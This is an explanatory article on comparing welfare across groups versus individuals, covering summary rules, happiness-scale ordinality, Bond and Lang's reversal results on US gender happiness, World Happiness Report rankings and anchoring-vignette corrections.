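# Comparing the welfare of groups and comparing the welfare of individuals

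## From comparing two people to comparing two groups

People often compare the welfare of groups in politics, medicine and research. A survey office reports that one nation is happier than another, a health department finds that one racial group is in worse health, or an auditor concludes that a piece of software harms women more than it harms men. In all these claims, welfare means how well a life goes for the one living it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) set out the usual candidates: pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or having the things on some objective list, such as understanding, close relationships and freedom. The difficulties of comparing groups arise whichever of these is right.

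An intergroup comparison is a judgement that one group is better off than another, or that it gains or loses more. An interpersonal comparison is the same sort of judgement about two individuals. If someone can already compare individuals, does comparing groups bring any further difficulty?

### Comparing two people

The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines that he has a ticket to a Mozart concert he cannot attend, and wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. This question compares gains in welfare. Asking which friend is better off compares levels of welfare, and the answer may differ, since the friend who would enjoy the concert most may not be the best off. Greaves and Lederman compare levels when they say that either of them is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. They compare gains and losses when they say that a donor who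 gives five dollars towards mosquito nets loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. Ethical theories differ in which comparisons they require. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so applying it requires judging whether one person's gain exceeds another's loss. John Rawls's maximin principle judges a society by its worst-off members, so applying it requires comparing levels to identify them.

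Numbers only represent welfare, much as grams and kilograms represent the same mass, as Nebel (2023) argues in *Ethics without numbers*. How much information they carry depends on which changes of scale would preserve the facts they represent. Ordinal information gives only the order of welfare levels, so any rescaling that keeps the order works equally well. Cardinal information also gives the relative size of the gaps between levels, so it permits only rescalings like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiply every figure by the same positive number and add a constant. Harsanyi shows that someone who thinks welfare is merely ordinal can still say that Ann is better off than Bob, but not that Ann gained more than Bob did. If Ann's gains were comparable in size with Bob's, one of Bob's gains could serve as a yardstick for comparing Ann's gains with each other, and her welfare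 would be cardinal.

Some economists have doubted that anyone can compare welfare between people. Lionel Robbins, the most influential of them, argued that we can verify comparisons within one person's life by introspection or observation, but that nobody can look into another person's mind. An article on Mises Wire, a libertarian institute's site, recounts how he came to this view. Robbins considered comparisons between people to be value judgements, and he was willing to make them. Harsanyi replied that people differ in their capacity for satisfaction because of their genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect these causes with welfare in everyone. We know these laws poorly, so mistakes are likely, but a judgement that may be mistaken can still be meaningful. Greaves and Lederman find it implausible that there are no facts about how different people's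 welfare compares, and add that no sane analysis of large public policies could do without such comparisons. It is harder to explain what makes the comparisons true. A hedonist can appeal to similar brain states, and an objective-list theorist to people's circumstances. Someone who identifies welfare with satisfied preferences starts with a separate ranking for each person and has no obvious way to compare one person's ranking with another's.

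### Three kinds of group

The word "group" can mean at least three things. Women are a category, whose members share a feature but need not have anything to do with one another. The speakers of a language are a community, because they share a practice that none of them could keep up alone. A tribe with a council is an organised body, with rules of membership, offices and a procedure for reaching decisions.

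Philosophers of group rights make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* reports Peter French's contrast between an aggregate, such as the people at a bus stop or all middle-income earners, and a conglomerate, such as the Red Cross or a business corporation. Dwight Newman distinguishes a set of people, which becomes a different set when someone leaves, from what he calls a collectivity, which remains the same one. Communities fit neither category neatly. People think of the Kurds or the Poles as a single nation that lasts through many generations, with or without a state, but the boundaries of ethnic and linguistic groups shift, and often no body has the authority to settle them.

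The members of a tribe may be at once a category in the census, a community with its own language, and an organised body that can sign an agreement, so a claim that "the tribe" is worse off could concern any of these. Some categories are also more worth comparing than others. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, imagines a society in which people with surnames from A to M earn more than people with surnames from N to Z by coincidence. This gap is calculated in the same way as a pay gap between men and women. But laws, customs and institutions treat people as men or as women, which helps to explain how their lives go, whereas nothing in the example treats people differently because of their surname.

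### What a group comparison adds

Suppose that someone can compare any two individuals. A comparison of groups may still require up to five further steps.

1. Someone has to decide who belongs. Different boundaries give different groups, and the averages move with the boundaries.
2. The measure has to mean the same thing in each group, a property that statisticians call measurement invariance. Harsanyi warns that errors are likeliest about people whose culture and social background differ greatly from one's own. In a large sample, errors that scatter at random mostly cancel out. An error that affects every member of one group in the same direction does not.
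3. Someone has to choose a summary rule, which turns the members' welfare into one figure for the group. The average, the median and the level of the worst off are all summary rules. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also describe leximin, which compares the worst off in each group, then the next worst off if those are level, and so on upwards.
4. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about members has to justify the inference separately, because a figure for the group may fit few of the people in it.
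5. Someone has to decide whether the group has a good of its own, apart from the good of its members. The question hardly arises for people with surnames from A to M. It does arise for a people with a language, a territory and a government.

Some comparisons stop at the third step. For example, a ranking of national averages need not imply anything about a particular citizen, though readers often draw conclusions about individuals from it.

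### Two rival theses

On one view, which we can call the summary thesis, comparisons between individuals, together with a rule for summarizing them, settle every comparison between groups. On this view there are no further facts about welfare, though people may lack the information to make the comparisons or disagree about the rule. The thesis fits value individualism, the view that only the good of individuals matters in itself.

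The best formal case for it comes from Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2009), in *Universal Social Orderings*. They construct a single ranking for populations of any size, so that "is she better off than he is?" and "is this country better off than that one?" become instances of the same question. Each entry in the ranking records what a population's members consume and prefer. To compare a population of two with a population of three, one of their rules takes three copies of the first and two copies of the second, giving six people on each side, and then applies leximin. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma derive this rule from a short list of requirements. These include that the ranking must respect each person's own preferences, that a transfer to someone with less of everything must not make matters worse if the two have the same tastes and the giver still ends up with more, and that copying a whole population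 must not change its place in the ranking. The last requirement seems right for international comparisons, since it would be odd to call Luxembourg worse off than China merely because it is smaller.

Their method also deals with a puzzle that Amartya Sen had met, in which each of two populations is better off than the other by its own tastes. Sen's criterion left some such pairs unranked. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma obtain a complete ranking because they first require a ranking of individual situations, even between people with different tastes, and then extend it to groups. Much the same considerations govern the extension whichever ranking of individuals one starts with. The summary thesis needs this separation between ranking individuals and extending the ranking to groups. But the separation is not evidence against a good of the group as such, because the model contains only members, their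 goods and their preferences.

The opposing view, the remainder thesis, is that something is left over even when every member's welfare is known and the rule is fixed. Its defenders disagree about what that is. Some point to goods that people can enjoy only together, such as friendship, a team game or a common language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the natural answer, that such goods can still be good for the individuals who share them. A bolder claim, found in theories of group interests, is that some groups have a value independent of what they contribute to their members' lives. Blackorby and Bossert cite a test from the political philosopher Robert Goodin that counts against this claim. Under the test, one state of affairs can be better for a society than another only if it is better for at least one member. Without the test, they think, a policy might be an empty gesture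 that helps nobody and harms some. Anyone who believes in irreducible group value has to reject the test and explain why benefiting a group without benefiting any of its members is more than a gesture.

Lyon seeks a middle position, accepting that individuals are the ultimate source of value but denying that every judgement must therefore be about individuals. When women in some countries changed what society expected of them in the later twentieth century, they altered the prospects of people not yet born, whom nobody could have listed at the time. A study of how a policy affects each present member of a group would miss such a change. Defenders of the summary thesis can reply that the list of members was incomplete, and that the benefit still goes to persons even when nobody can name them. Although this reply seems correct about whose welfare is at stake, it does not help researchers, who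 cannot survey the unborn but can observe the position of women now.

### A worked example

Suppose group A has two members, with welfare levels 1 and 9, and group B has two members, with levels 4 and 5. These levels rank all four people from worst off to best off. Taking the square root of each level changes the numbers but preserves this ranking.

| | Welfare levels | Average | Square roots | Average of the roots |
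|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 and 9 | 5 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Group B | 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 2 and about 2.24 | about 2.12 |

Group A has the higher average on the first scale but the lower average on the second. Both scales rank the four people in the same order, with one member of A at the bottom, the two members of B in the middle, and the other member of A at the top. If welfare is merely ordinal, neither scale is more accurate, so the question of which group has the higher average has no answer. A theorem about surveys that offer a few ordered answers generalises this point.

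This example is consistent with the summary thesis, even though every ranking of individuals is in place and the comparison of groups remains open. A's better-off member leads B's by 4 on the first scale, while A's worse-off member trails B's by 3. On the second scale, the lead is about 0.76 and the shortfall is 1. The only fact missing for comparing the averages is whether the lead is larger than the shortfall, and that is a comparison of differences in welfare between individuals. The example does show that a ranking that identifies the worst-off person may not be enough to compare two averages.

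Other rules require less. If groups are judged by the level of their worst-off member, B wins on both scales, by 4 to 1 and by 2 to 1. Sometimes the order of welfare levels is enough even to compare averages. If A's worse-off member rises from 1 to 4.5, A stochastically dominates B, meaning that the share of A below any given welfare level is never larger than the share of B below it, and is smaller at some levels. Each member of A can then be paired with a member of B who is worse off, so no rescaling that keeps the order can make B's average higher.

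Even with cardinal information, two people could agree about every fact in the example and still disagree about which group is doing better, because they could use different rules. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of rules that ranges from adding up everyone's welfare to considering only the level of the worst off. A person at level u contributes −e^(−γu) to the group's score, and a larger γ gives more weight to the worse off. With the original levels of 1 and 9 in A and 4 and 5 in B, A scores higher when γ is 0.06 and B scores higher when it is 0.07. At 0.07, a small gain to someone at level 1 counts for about 1.75 times as much as the same gain to someone at level 9, which is not an extreme degree of concern for the badly off.

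### Variation within groups, and groups of different sizes

An average also conceals how far members differ from one another. Take two more invented groups, on a cardinal scale this time. Group C has members at 2, 4, 6 and 8, with an average of 5, and group D has members at 4, 6, 8 and 10, with an average of 7. The average of all eight people is 6. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean, and for the eight together it is 6. It splits exactly into two parts:

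total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages around the overall average

If the groups differ in size, each is weighted by its number of members. In C, the squared distances from the group's average of 5 are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. In D, the squared distances from that group's average also average 5. Each group's average is 1 away from the overall average, so the variation between the groups is 1. The total is 6, so five sixths of the variation is among members of the same group.

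D dominates C, so D has the higher average under any rescaling that keeps the order. But if we draw one member of each group at random, the member of D is better off in only ten of the sixteen possible pairs. The two are equally well off in three pairs, and the member of C is better off in the other three. If everyone in C were at 5 and everyone in D at 7, the averages would still differ by 2 points, but the member of D would be better off in every pair.

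The comparison can also depend on the size of the groups. A group of 10 people at level 6 has a total of 60, and a group of 100 people at level 3 has a total of 300, so the larger group has the greater total but half the average. Harsanyi observes that the sum and the average rank outcomes the same way as long as the number of people is fixed, but two countries seldom have the same number of people. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma think it reasonable to ignore size when comparing the living standards of countries, but allow that a person asking how large the world's population should be may care about it. Size also matters when the two groups are combined, because the average for all 110 people is about 3.3, while the average of the two group averages is 4.5.

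Averages can also change when nobody's welfare changes. Suppose the census office reclassifies the member of D at level 6 as a member of C. The average of C rises from 5 to 5.2, and the average of D rises from 7 to about 7.3. Both groups appear to have improved, but all eight people are as well off as before.

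## Men's and women's happiness in American surveys

By many objective measures, American women's lives improved a great deal after 1970. Their wages rose relative to men's, their education overtook men's, and they gained far more control over when to have children. But *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2009) found that women's reported happiness fell over the same period, both absolutely and relative to men's. Its main evidence comes from the General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey that began in 1972 and had about 1,500 respondents in a typical early year. Interviewers ask, "Taken all together, how would you say things are these days", and respondents choose "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy".

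In 1972 women were about 4 percentage points more likely than men to call themselves very happy, and by 2006 they were about 1 point less likely. They also went from being 1 point less likely to 1 point more likely than men to call themselves not too happy. Stevenson and Wolfers combined the answers into one index using an ordered probit, a statistical model that treats each answer as a range on a continuous scale of happiness and assumes that happiness follows a normal distribution. On this index women lost about 0.13 of a standard deviation relative to men. Stevenson and Wolfers compare the loss to the effect of unemployment rising by 8.5 percentage points.

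Stevenson and Wolfers found similar declines in women's happiness relative to men's among young and old, among working and stay-at-home mothers, and in eleven of the twelve European countries they examined separately. But *'Paradoxical' decline?*, a later article using the DDB Needham Life Style Survey, reports that American men's and women's life satisfaction fell by similar amounts between 1985 and 2005. Stevenson and Wolfers did not claim to know the cause of the relative decline they found. Women's expectations may have risen faster than society could meet them, or women may have changed how they answer the question about happiness.

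### Better answers with a lower average

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2014) argue that it is almost impossible to rank the average happiness of two groups, such as men and women, even if both use the three answers in exactly the same way. This is because a person who answers "very happy" reports being above some cut-off, but not how far above it. Happiness also has no agreed unit, so nobody can say whether the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is larger than the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

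Their first example has two invented groups.

| Group | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy | Estimated standard deviation | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 55% | 1.40 | −0.18 |
| B | 15% | 30% | 55% | 1.10 | −0.14 |

A's answers look better. The same share of each group chose the lowest answer, and a larger share of A chose the highest, so A's answers stochastically dominate B's. If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.60.

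Now suppose that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group, with the lower cut-off at 0 and the upper one at 1. In group A, 55% of people are below 0 and 80% are below 1, so the cut-offs are 0.126 and 0.842 standard deviations above the average. This 1-unit gap equals 0.716 standard deviations, so A's standard deviation is 1/0.716, or 1.40, and its average is −0.126 × 1.40, or −0.18. In group B, 55% are also below 0, but 85% are below 1, which puts the upper cut-off 1.036 standard deviations above the average. The same steps give B a standard deviation of 1.10 and an average of −0.14, so B is happier on average.

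This happens because a normal distribution is symmetrical. A's larger share of very happy people implies a wider spread, which also pushes A's unhappy members further below zero. No respondent reported being further below zero, so this part of the estimate comes from assuming a normal distribution. Bond and Lang note that normal distributions produce such odd results when the median person gives one of the extreme answers, but in American data the median person usually answers "pretty happy".

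If we change the scale by multiplying every level above zero by 1.5, A leads again, with an average of 0.06 to B's 0.05. Everyone keeps the same place in the order and would still give the same answer, so we cannot tell from the survey which scale is right.

### The crossing theorem

Bond and Lang proved that this problem is general. They assume that two groups' distributions have the same shape and differ only in their centre, m, and their spread, s. Normal distributions meet this condition, with the average as m and the standard deviation as s. For each group, draw a curve showing the share of members below each level of happiness. The curves cross where that level is the same number of spreads from both centres:

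(u − m₁)/s₁ = (u − m₂)/s₂, which gives u = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

This is a finite number unless the spreads are equal. The group with the wider spread has more members at or under any level below this number, and fewer at or under any level above it. Neither group therefore dominates the other, and a group must dominate to have the higher average on every scale that preserves the order of individuals.

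Another of their examples shows how to reverse the ranking of two groups' average happiness. In group A, 20% are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. In group B, the figures are 28%, 53% and 19%, so B has more very happy people and fewer not too happy ones. If happiness is normally distributed in both groups, B's average is 0.60 and A's is 0.50. But B's standard deviation is also larger, at 0.68 against 0.59, so the cumulative distributions cross at −0.163, with about 13% of each group below that point.

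The difference between the averages equals the area between the two curves, counted as positive where B is ahead and negative where A is ahead. B is ahead by an area of 0.107 above the crossing and A by 0.006 below it, so B's average is higher by 0.101. Stretching the scale below the crossing by a factor of c multiplies the lower area by c and leaves the upper area unchanged, so A has the higher average once c exceeds about 18. If the group with the higher average has the narrower spread, as in the first example, reversing the order requires stretching the scale above the crossing instead.

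Smoother changes of scale, which may seem less absurd than an eighteenfold stretch, can also reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang often replace each level u with −e^(−cu), which widens the differences among unhappy people and compresses those among happy people. In this example, A overtakes B when c exceeds about 1.75.

The comparison would hold if the spreads were equal, but two large samples will almost never give exactly equal estimates. A statistical test that fails to find a difference does not help much either, because the spreads could still differ slightly and the theorem requires them to be exactly equal.

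Stevenson and Wolfers defend happiness questions by pointing out that people's answers correlate with smiling, heart rate and their friends' judgements of them. In a later draft, Bond and Lang (2016) accept that the answers may measure happiness well, but reply that such correlations do not establish the size of the gaps between levels of happiness. Test scores also correlate with later wages, yet most researchers accept that the scores only rank pupils.

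### Reversing the gender result

Bond and Lang grouped the General Social Survey's first five rounds and its last five.

| | Men, 1972–76 | Women, 1972–76 | Men, 1998–2006 | Women, 1998–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 33.7% | 38.4% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Pretty happy | 53.0% | 49.3% | 56.6% | 55.3% |
| Not too happy | 13.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| Average, if normal | 0.727 | 0.798 | 0.742 | 0.748 |
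| Variance, if normal | 0.424 | 0.471 | 0.346 | 0.367 |

If happiness is normally distributed, women's average lead over men fell from 0.071 to 0.006. But women in the 1970s also had the widest spread of the four groups, so a scale that magnifies differences among the unhappy lowers their average most. Bond and Lang found that if happiness u is rescaled as −e^(−cu), with c at 3.9 or more, women gained on men over the period. On that scale, the very happy all fall between −0.02 and 0 and the pretty happy between −1 and −0.02, while the not too happy extend downwards without limit. Bond and Lang concede that this distribution is fairly skewed, but it fits the answers exactly as well as the normal one.

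In a longer analysis, Bond and Lang (2018) estimated the trend year by year. A mild skew (c = 0.35) was enough to make women's relative decline statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the trend reversed only when c reached 4.7. Happiness would be as skewed as American incomes at c = 2.10 and as skewed as American wealth at c = 2.74, though in the opposite direction, with the long tail among the unhappy. Their evidence is a reason to be less confident in the decline, but it gives less support to the claim that women gained.

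### Nine areas of happiness research

The 2018 analysis, an appendix to Bond and Lang's (2019) article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, covers nine well-known areas of research. In each, Bond and Lang first asked whether the answers could rank the groups without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. When a question has three possible answers, such a ranking requires that nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest. The share of the happier group giving the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one. No comparison met these conditions.

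They then assumed normal distributions and looked for a skew that would overturn each result. A left skew magnifies differences among the unhappy, and a right skew magnifies differences among the happy. The table compares the size of the necessary skew, regardless of direction, with that of American incomes and wealth.

| Result with normal distributions | Skew that overturns it |
|---|---|
| Women's happiness fell relative to men's | Left, greater than wealth |
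| American happiness fell as national income rose | Left, less than incomes |
| People living with children are less happy | Left, about as much as wealth |
| Italian and Dutch men are least satisfied in middle age | Left, about as much as wealth |
| Moving to a less poor area made people happier | Right, less than incomes |
| Married men are happier than never-married men | Right, less than incomes |
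| Higher unemployment lowers life satisfaction | Right, no more than incomes |
| Disabled people are less satisfied | Right, greater than wealth |
| Married women are happier than never-married women | Left, far greater than wealth |

The ranking of countries, the remaining area, also changed a great deal with the skew. Bond and Lang conclude that a skew no greater than that of wealth can reverse or eliminate nearly all the results, with exceptions for disability and married women. The gender trend is among the results eliminated rather than reversed, since only a more extreme skew reverses it.

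These skews cannot all be right, so someone who assumes a left skew to deny that children make people less happy cannot also assume a right skew to deny that moving to a less poor area helped. Bond and Lang suggest that researchers might come to agree on what they call the Tolstoy assumption, that unhappiness varies much more than happiness does. Under that assumption, happiness has a left skew, and the finding that moving helped would very probably stand.

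The skewing formula uses the same calculation as −e^(−γu), the rule that gave extra weight to the worse off in the earlier discussion of how to summarise a group. That rule expressed a moral view about people whose welfare we already knew, while the skewing formula is a claim about how unhappy people are. Two researchers could agree that the badly off deserve priority and still disagree about how far below the rest they are.

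### Can new scores reverse a result?

In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) distinguish two ways to reverse a result. One is to give the answers new scores, such as 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The other is to assume that people who give the same answer differ in some way the survey did not record.

With three possible answers, if one group has both a larger share who are very happy and a larger share who are at least pretty happy, it has the higher average under any scores that increase from the least happy answer to the most happy. New scores can reverse a result only if one group is ahead on one of these shares and the other group is ahead on the other. This is stochastic dominance again, but applied to the answers rather than to the happiness behind them.

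The relationship between American happiness and national income fails this test, because as income per person rose, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell. Kaiser and Vendrik calculate that average happiness rises with income if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". They think a ratio that large may be plausible, but no choice of scores made the positive relationship statistically significant.

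The gender result passes the test. Between the two periods, women's lead over men in the share who were very happy shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 0.9. In the share who were at least pretty happy, their 1.0-point lead became a 0.5-point deficit. Because both measures moved against women, their average fell relative to men's under any scoring that gives happier answers higher scores. Bond and Lang's reversal therefore has to come from differences among people who gave the same answer.

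The Moving to Opportunity housing experiment in the table shows how much can depend on those differences. Researchers used a lottery to offer families in poor areas vouchers for renting in less poor ones. Among people who moved with a voucher, 26.2% were very happy and 17.4% not too happy, compared with 24.2% and 28.8% in the matching control group. The movers did better at both ends, but if happiness is normally distributed in each group, the control group has the wider spread. The cumulative curves then cross within the "very happy" range, with about 83% of each group below that point. To reverse the result, we have to believe that the control group had more extremely happy people even though it had fewer very happy ones. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals of this kind highly speculative.

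Bond and Lang reasonably answer that broad categories can mislead. Actors have a relatively high average income, but most earn very little, so a survey with three income brackets could make them look worse paid than people in an occupation with a lower average. We can check this for income by counting the money inside each bracket, but we cannot check whether the extra-happy people in the control group exist. We cannot rule them out either, so Kaiser and Vendrik's test makes the gender result more credible without proving it.

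### Medians and evidence about scale use

Another reply is to compare medians. Stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle of a group, so if one group's median member is happier than another's, no stretching can reverse that. In Bond and Lang's estimates, the median woman's happiness fell from 0.798 to 0.748, while the median man's rose from 0.727 to 0.742 (in a normal distribution the median equals the average). Because one fell and the other rose, the median woman's happiness declined relative to the median man's on every scale that keeps happiness levels in the same order.

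But comparing medians still requires an assumption about how happiness is distributed among people who give the same answer, because the median man and the median woman both answered "pretty happy" in both periods. A median also does not reflect how badly off the people at the bottom are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, accept that medians are more robust but still use averages, because most economic and policy questions concern averages.

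Kaiser and Lepinteur instead tried to find out how unevenly people use scales. They surveyed 1,268 British adults and measured unevenness from 0, where every step on the scale is the same size, to 1, where a single step contains all the difference. They used four methods:

- They asked half the respondents to treat a life-satisfaction scale as having equal steps, and compared their answers with everyone else's.
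- They compared people's ratings of their own height, from extremely short to extremely tall, with their height in feet and inches.
- They did the same for weight.
- They had people set sliders to show how far apart they thought the answers were.

The estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. The methods gave different results for which steps were larger, but all of them suggested that people depart only mildly from equal steps.

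Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 72 published papers on wellbeing, with 3,163 estimates of main interest. About 20% of results could change direction under a plausible degree of unevenness in how people use the response scale, and about 60% could if the answers gave only an order and any increasing scores were acceptable. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure than their directions. For example, estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment could vary tenfold under plausible scale use.

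These figures weaken the claim that happiness research can establish almost nothing, but they do not refute Bond and Lang's theorem. They describe what happens when the answers are scored differently. To extend them to underlying happiness, Kaiser and Lepinteur have to assume that differences in happiness among people who give the same answer do not outweigh the differences between answers. They report some evidence for this assumption, and agree that without it almost any result could be in the wrong direction. They also tested an eleven-point scale, while the General Social Survey offers only three answers, and Kaiser and Vendrik think that people space their answers less evenly when they have only three.

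### Ranking two people and ranking two groups

Suppose that one woman says she is very happy, one man says he is pretty happy, and both mean the same thing by these words. Then she is happier than he is on any scale that keeps the answers in the same order. If both say they are pretty happy, their answers don't show who is happier, but a question with more answer options might. Neither comparison requires knowing how much happier one person is than the other.

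Comparing averages requires knowing how much happier some people are than others, as in the earlier example where one group has members at 1 and 9 and the other has members at 4 and 5. A survey could therefore rank every man and woman in America correctly by happiness and still leave open which sex is happier on average. The missing facts are still about individuals, which fits the summary thesis.

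Some questions about groups can be answered using only the order of the survey responses, from least to most happy. If we draw one man and one woman at random from the 1972–76 respondents, the woman gives the happier answer in about 32% of pairs, the man does in about 27%, and they give the same answer in the rest. For 1998–2006, each gives the happier answer in about 28% of pairs. Assigning different scores to the responses would not change these figures as long as the order stayed the same. The figures support Stevenson and Wolfers's finding that women had lost their lead in reported happiness, but only if men and women mean the same thing by "very happy". That is doubtful, because an analysis from USC Schaeffer, a health policy centre in California, put both sexes' answers on a common scale and found women slightly less happy than men.

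## Ranking countries by happiness

People who speak different languages may not mean the same thing by "very happy", so anyone ranking countries by happiness has to assume that people interpret the survey question in much the same way. The best-known ranking, published each year in the World Happiness Report, uses the Gallup World Poll, which surveys more than 100,000 people a year in about 140 countries. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and to say which step they are on. This question, known as the Cantril ladder, does not mention happiness or satisfaction, which makes it easier to translate. It asks people to judge their lives as a whole, so a person may put herself on a high step on a day when she feels miserable.

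Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a year in a typical country. In the 2026 edition, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, averaged the answers from 2023 to 2025 and ranked 147 countries. These are some of their results:

| Place | Country | Average | Range of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finland | 7.764 | 1 |
| 2 | Iceland | 7.540 | 2–4 |
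| 3 | Denmark | 7.539 | 2–4 |
| 4 | Costa Rica | 7.439 | 2–4 |
| 5 | Sweden | 7.255 | 5–8 |
| 23 | United States | 6.816 | 12–30 |
| 38 | Italy | 6.574 | 26–46 |
| 49 | Jamaica | 6.305 | 30–73 |
| 147 | Afghanistan | 1.446 | 147 |

The last column shows which places a country could plausibly hold, given that Gallup interviewed only a sample of its people. Finland could plausibly hold only first place, but Iceland and Denmark differ by a thousandth of a point. The top twenty countries are within one point of each other, so a small change in a country's average can move it many places.

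Bond and Lang's theorem also applies to the ladder, since the ladder's steps are ordered answers too. Even if the steps are equally spaced, so that averages make sense, Finns and Italians with equally good lives might still choose different steps.

### Personal quirks and national habits

Random differences in how people answer survey questions make it much harder to compare two people than two countries. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, for example, and others are in a good mood when the interviewer calls. Suppose these quirks shift answers up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one Finn says 8 and one Icelander says 7, we can conclude very little, because the difference between two people's quirks has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. When we average n people's answers, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1/√n points, which is about 0.03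 for 1,000 people and 0.02 for 3,000.

Now suppose that everyone in one country also answers 0.3 points too high, perhaps because people there think it rude to complain. The average of 1,000 answers is then 0.3 points too high as well, and so is the average of a million. If b is the shared error and s is the standard deviation of the personal quirks, the typical error in the average is

√(b² + s²/n)

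With b at 0.3 and s at 1, this is 1.04 points for one person and 0.30 points for 1,000 people. Interviewing more people makes us more confident in the figure, but the figure is still wrong. The ranges in the table allow for chance variation in the sample, but not for a habit that everyone in the sample shares.

An error of 0.3 points would change this ranking considerably. Italy belongs in 18th place if Italians answer 0.3 points too low, and in 53rd if they answer 0.3 points too high. If Finns answer 0.3 points too high, Finland falls to third.

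A habit that all Finns share doesn't distort a comparison between two Finns, but it does distort a comparison between a Finn and an Icelander, and it distorts a comparison between their countries just as much. This is compatible with the summary thesis, since anyone who could correctly compare every Finn with every Icelander could also compare the two averages. But someone who can only compare people within the same country can't compare the countries, however many people she surveys.

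The economist Amartya Sen described a case in which a shared difference reverses a ranking. People in Kerala lived longer than people in other Indian states, yet they reported the most illness. Bihar had much worse schools and medical care and a lower life expectancy, but people there reported very little illness. Sen argued that people with an education and access to a doctor are more likely to recognise a condition as an illness, while people with neither may regard it as normal. He noted that Americans reported even more illness than Keralites. Official records can also contain a shared error, as when spending on care understates how ill one racial group is.

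Sen could detect the problem because he had life expectancy as a separate measure of health. Nobody has an equally good separate measure of life satisfaction, so researchers have looked for other ways to test whether people in different countries use the same scale differently.

### Rating the same imaginary lives

One method is to ask people in different countries to rate the same life. Researchers call a short description written for this purpose an anchoring vignette. Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2011), in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?*, used two vignettes in a survey of 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries:

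- John is a 63-year-old widower who still thinks about his wife a lot. His children and grandchildren visit regularly. He can make ends meet but has no money for extras, and heart problems have forced him to stop working.
- Carry is a 72-year-old widow who owns her house and has about €1,100 a month after tax. She has many friends, plays bridge and goes on holiday regularly, but arthritis makes housework painful.

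Respondents first rated their satisfaction with their own lives on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". They then used the same scale to rate how satisfied they thought John and Carry were.

More than 90% of the Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their own lives, compared with slightly over 60% of the Italians. But the Danes also rated John's satisfaction higher. More than 20% of them thought he was satisfied or very satisfied, while fewer than 10% of the Italians did. Nearly 80% of the Danes said the same of Carry, compared with 50 to 60% of respondents in most of the other countries and fewer than 40% in France.

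The ordered probit that Stevenson and Wolfers used gives everyone the same cut-offs between answers. To correct for differences in how generously people rate, Angelini and colleagues allowed the cut-offs to vary with country, age, health and other characteristics. If an Italian gives a lower answer than a Dane, we cannot tell from their own ratings whether she is less satisfied or has higher cut-offs. But if she also rates John and Carry lower, and both respondents imagine John and Carry the same way, her cut-offs must be higher.

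The median cut-off for "satisfied" was −1.00 among Danes and −0.27 among Italians, measured in standard deviations of the differences in satisfaction that respondents' recorded characteristics do not explain. A Dane at −0.5 would therefore call himself satisfied, while an Italian at the same level would call herself neither satisfied nor dissatisfied.

| | Same cut-offs for everyone | Cut-offs corrected with vignettes |
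|---|---|---|
| Denmark's place among the ten | 1st | 5th |
| Italy's place among the ten | 10th | 9th |
| Denmark's lead over Italy | 1.08 | 0.13 |

After the correction, Denmark's lead was too small to distinguish from zero. The Netherlands came first and the Czech Republic came last.

These figures compare people in different countries who have similar health, wealth, work and family lives. If Danes are healthier than Italians and more satisfied as a result, the comparison removes that advantage. The figures therefore do not show that older Danes and older Italians are equally satisfied on average. The study does suggest that much of the apparent difference between similar people in the two countries comes from how they use words like "satisfied".

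### What the vignettes assume

The correction assumes response consistency, meaning that people use the same cut-offs for themselves as for John and Carry. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that people in every country imagine the same life when they read a description.

The second assumption might fail if countries have different welfare states. A Dane may suppose that John, who has heart trouble, will have good care and a secure income, while an Italian may imagine him depending on his children. The Dane would then rate John higher. The model would attribute her higher rating to a generous use of the word "satisfied", and the correction would introduce a shared error by wrongly lowering Denmark's score.

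Angelini and colleagues reply that the ratings do not follow the generosity of welfare states. Twice as many Czechs as Swedes thought John was satisfied or very satisfied, and Swedes and Danes rated the vignettes quite differently although their institutions are similar. They also report that about 92% of respondents ranked the two lives consistently with the overall order, in which Carry is more satisfied than John. This is weak evidence, because people who imagined both lives as somewhat better would still rank them the same way. It is stronger evidence that when Angelini and colleagues estimated the model separately for Protestant, Catholic and formerly communist countries, the gaps between countries within each group hardly changed.

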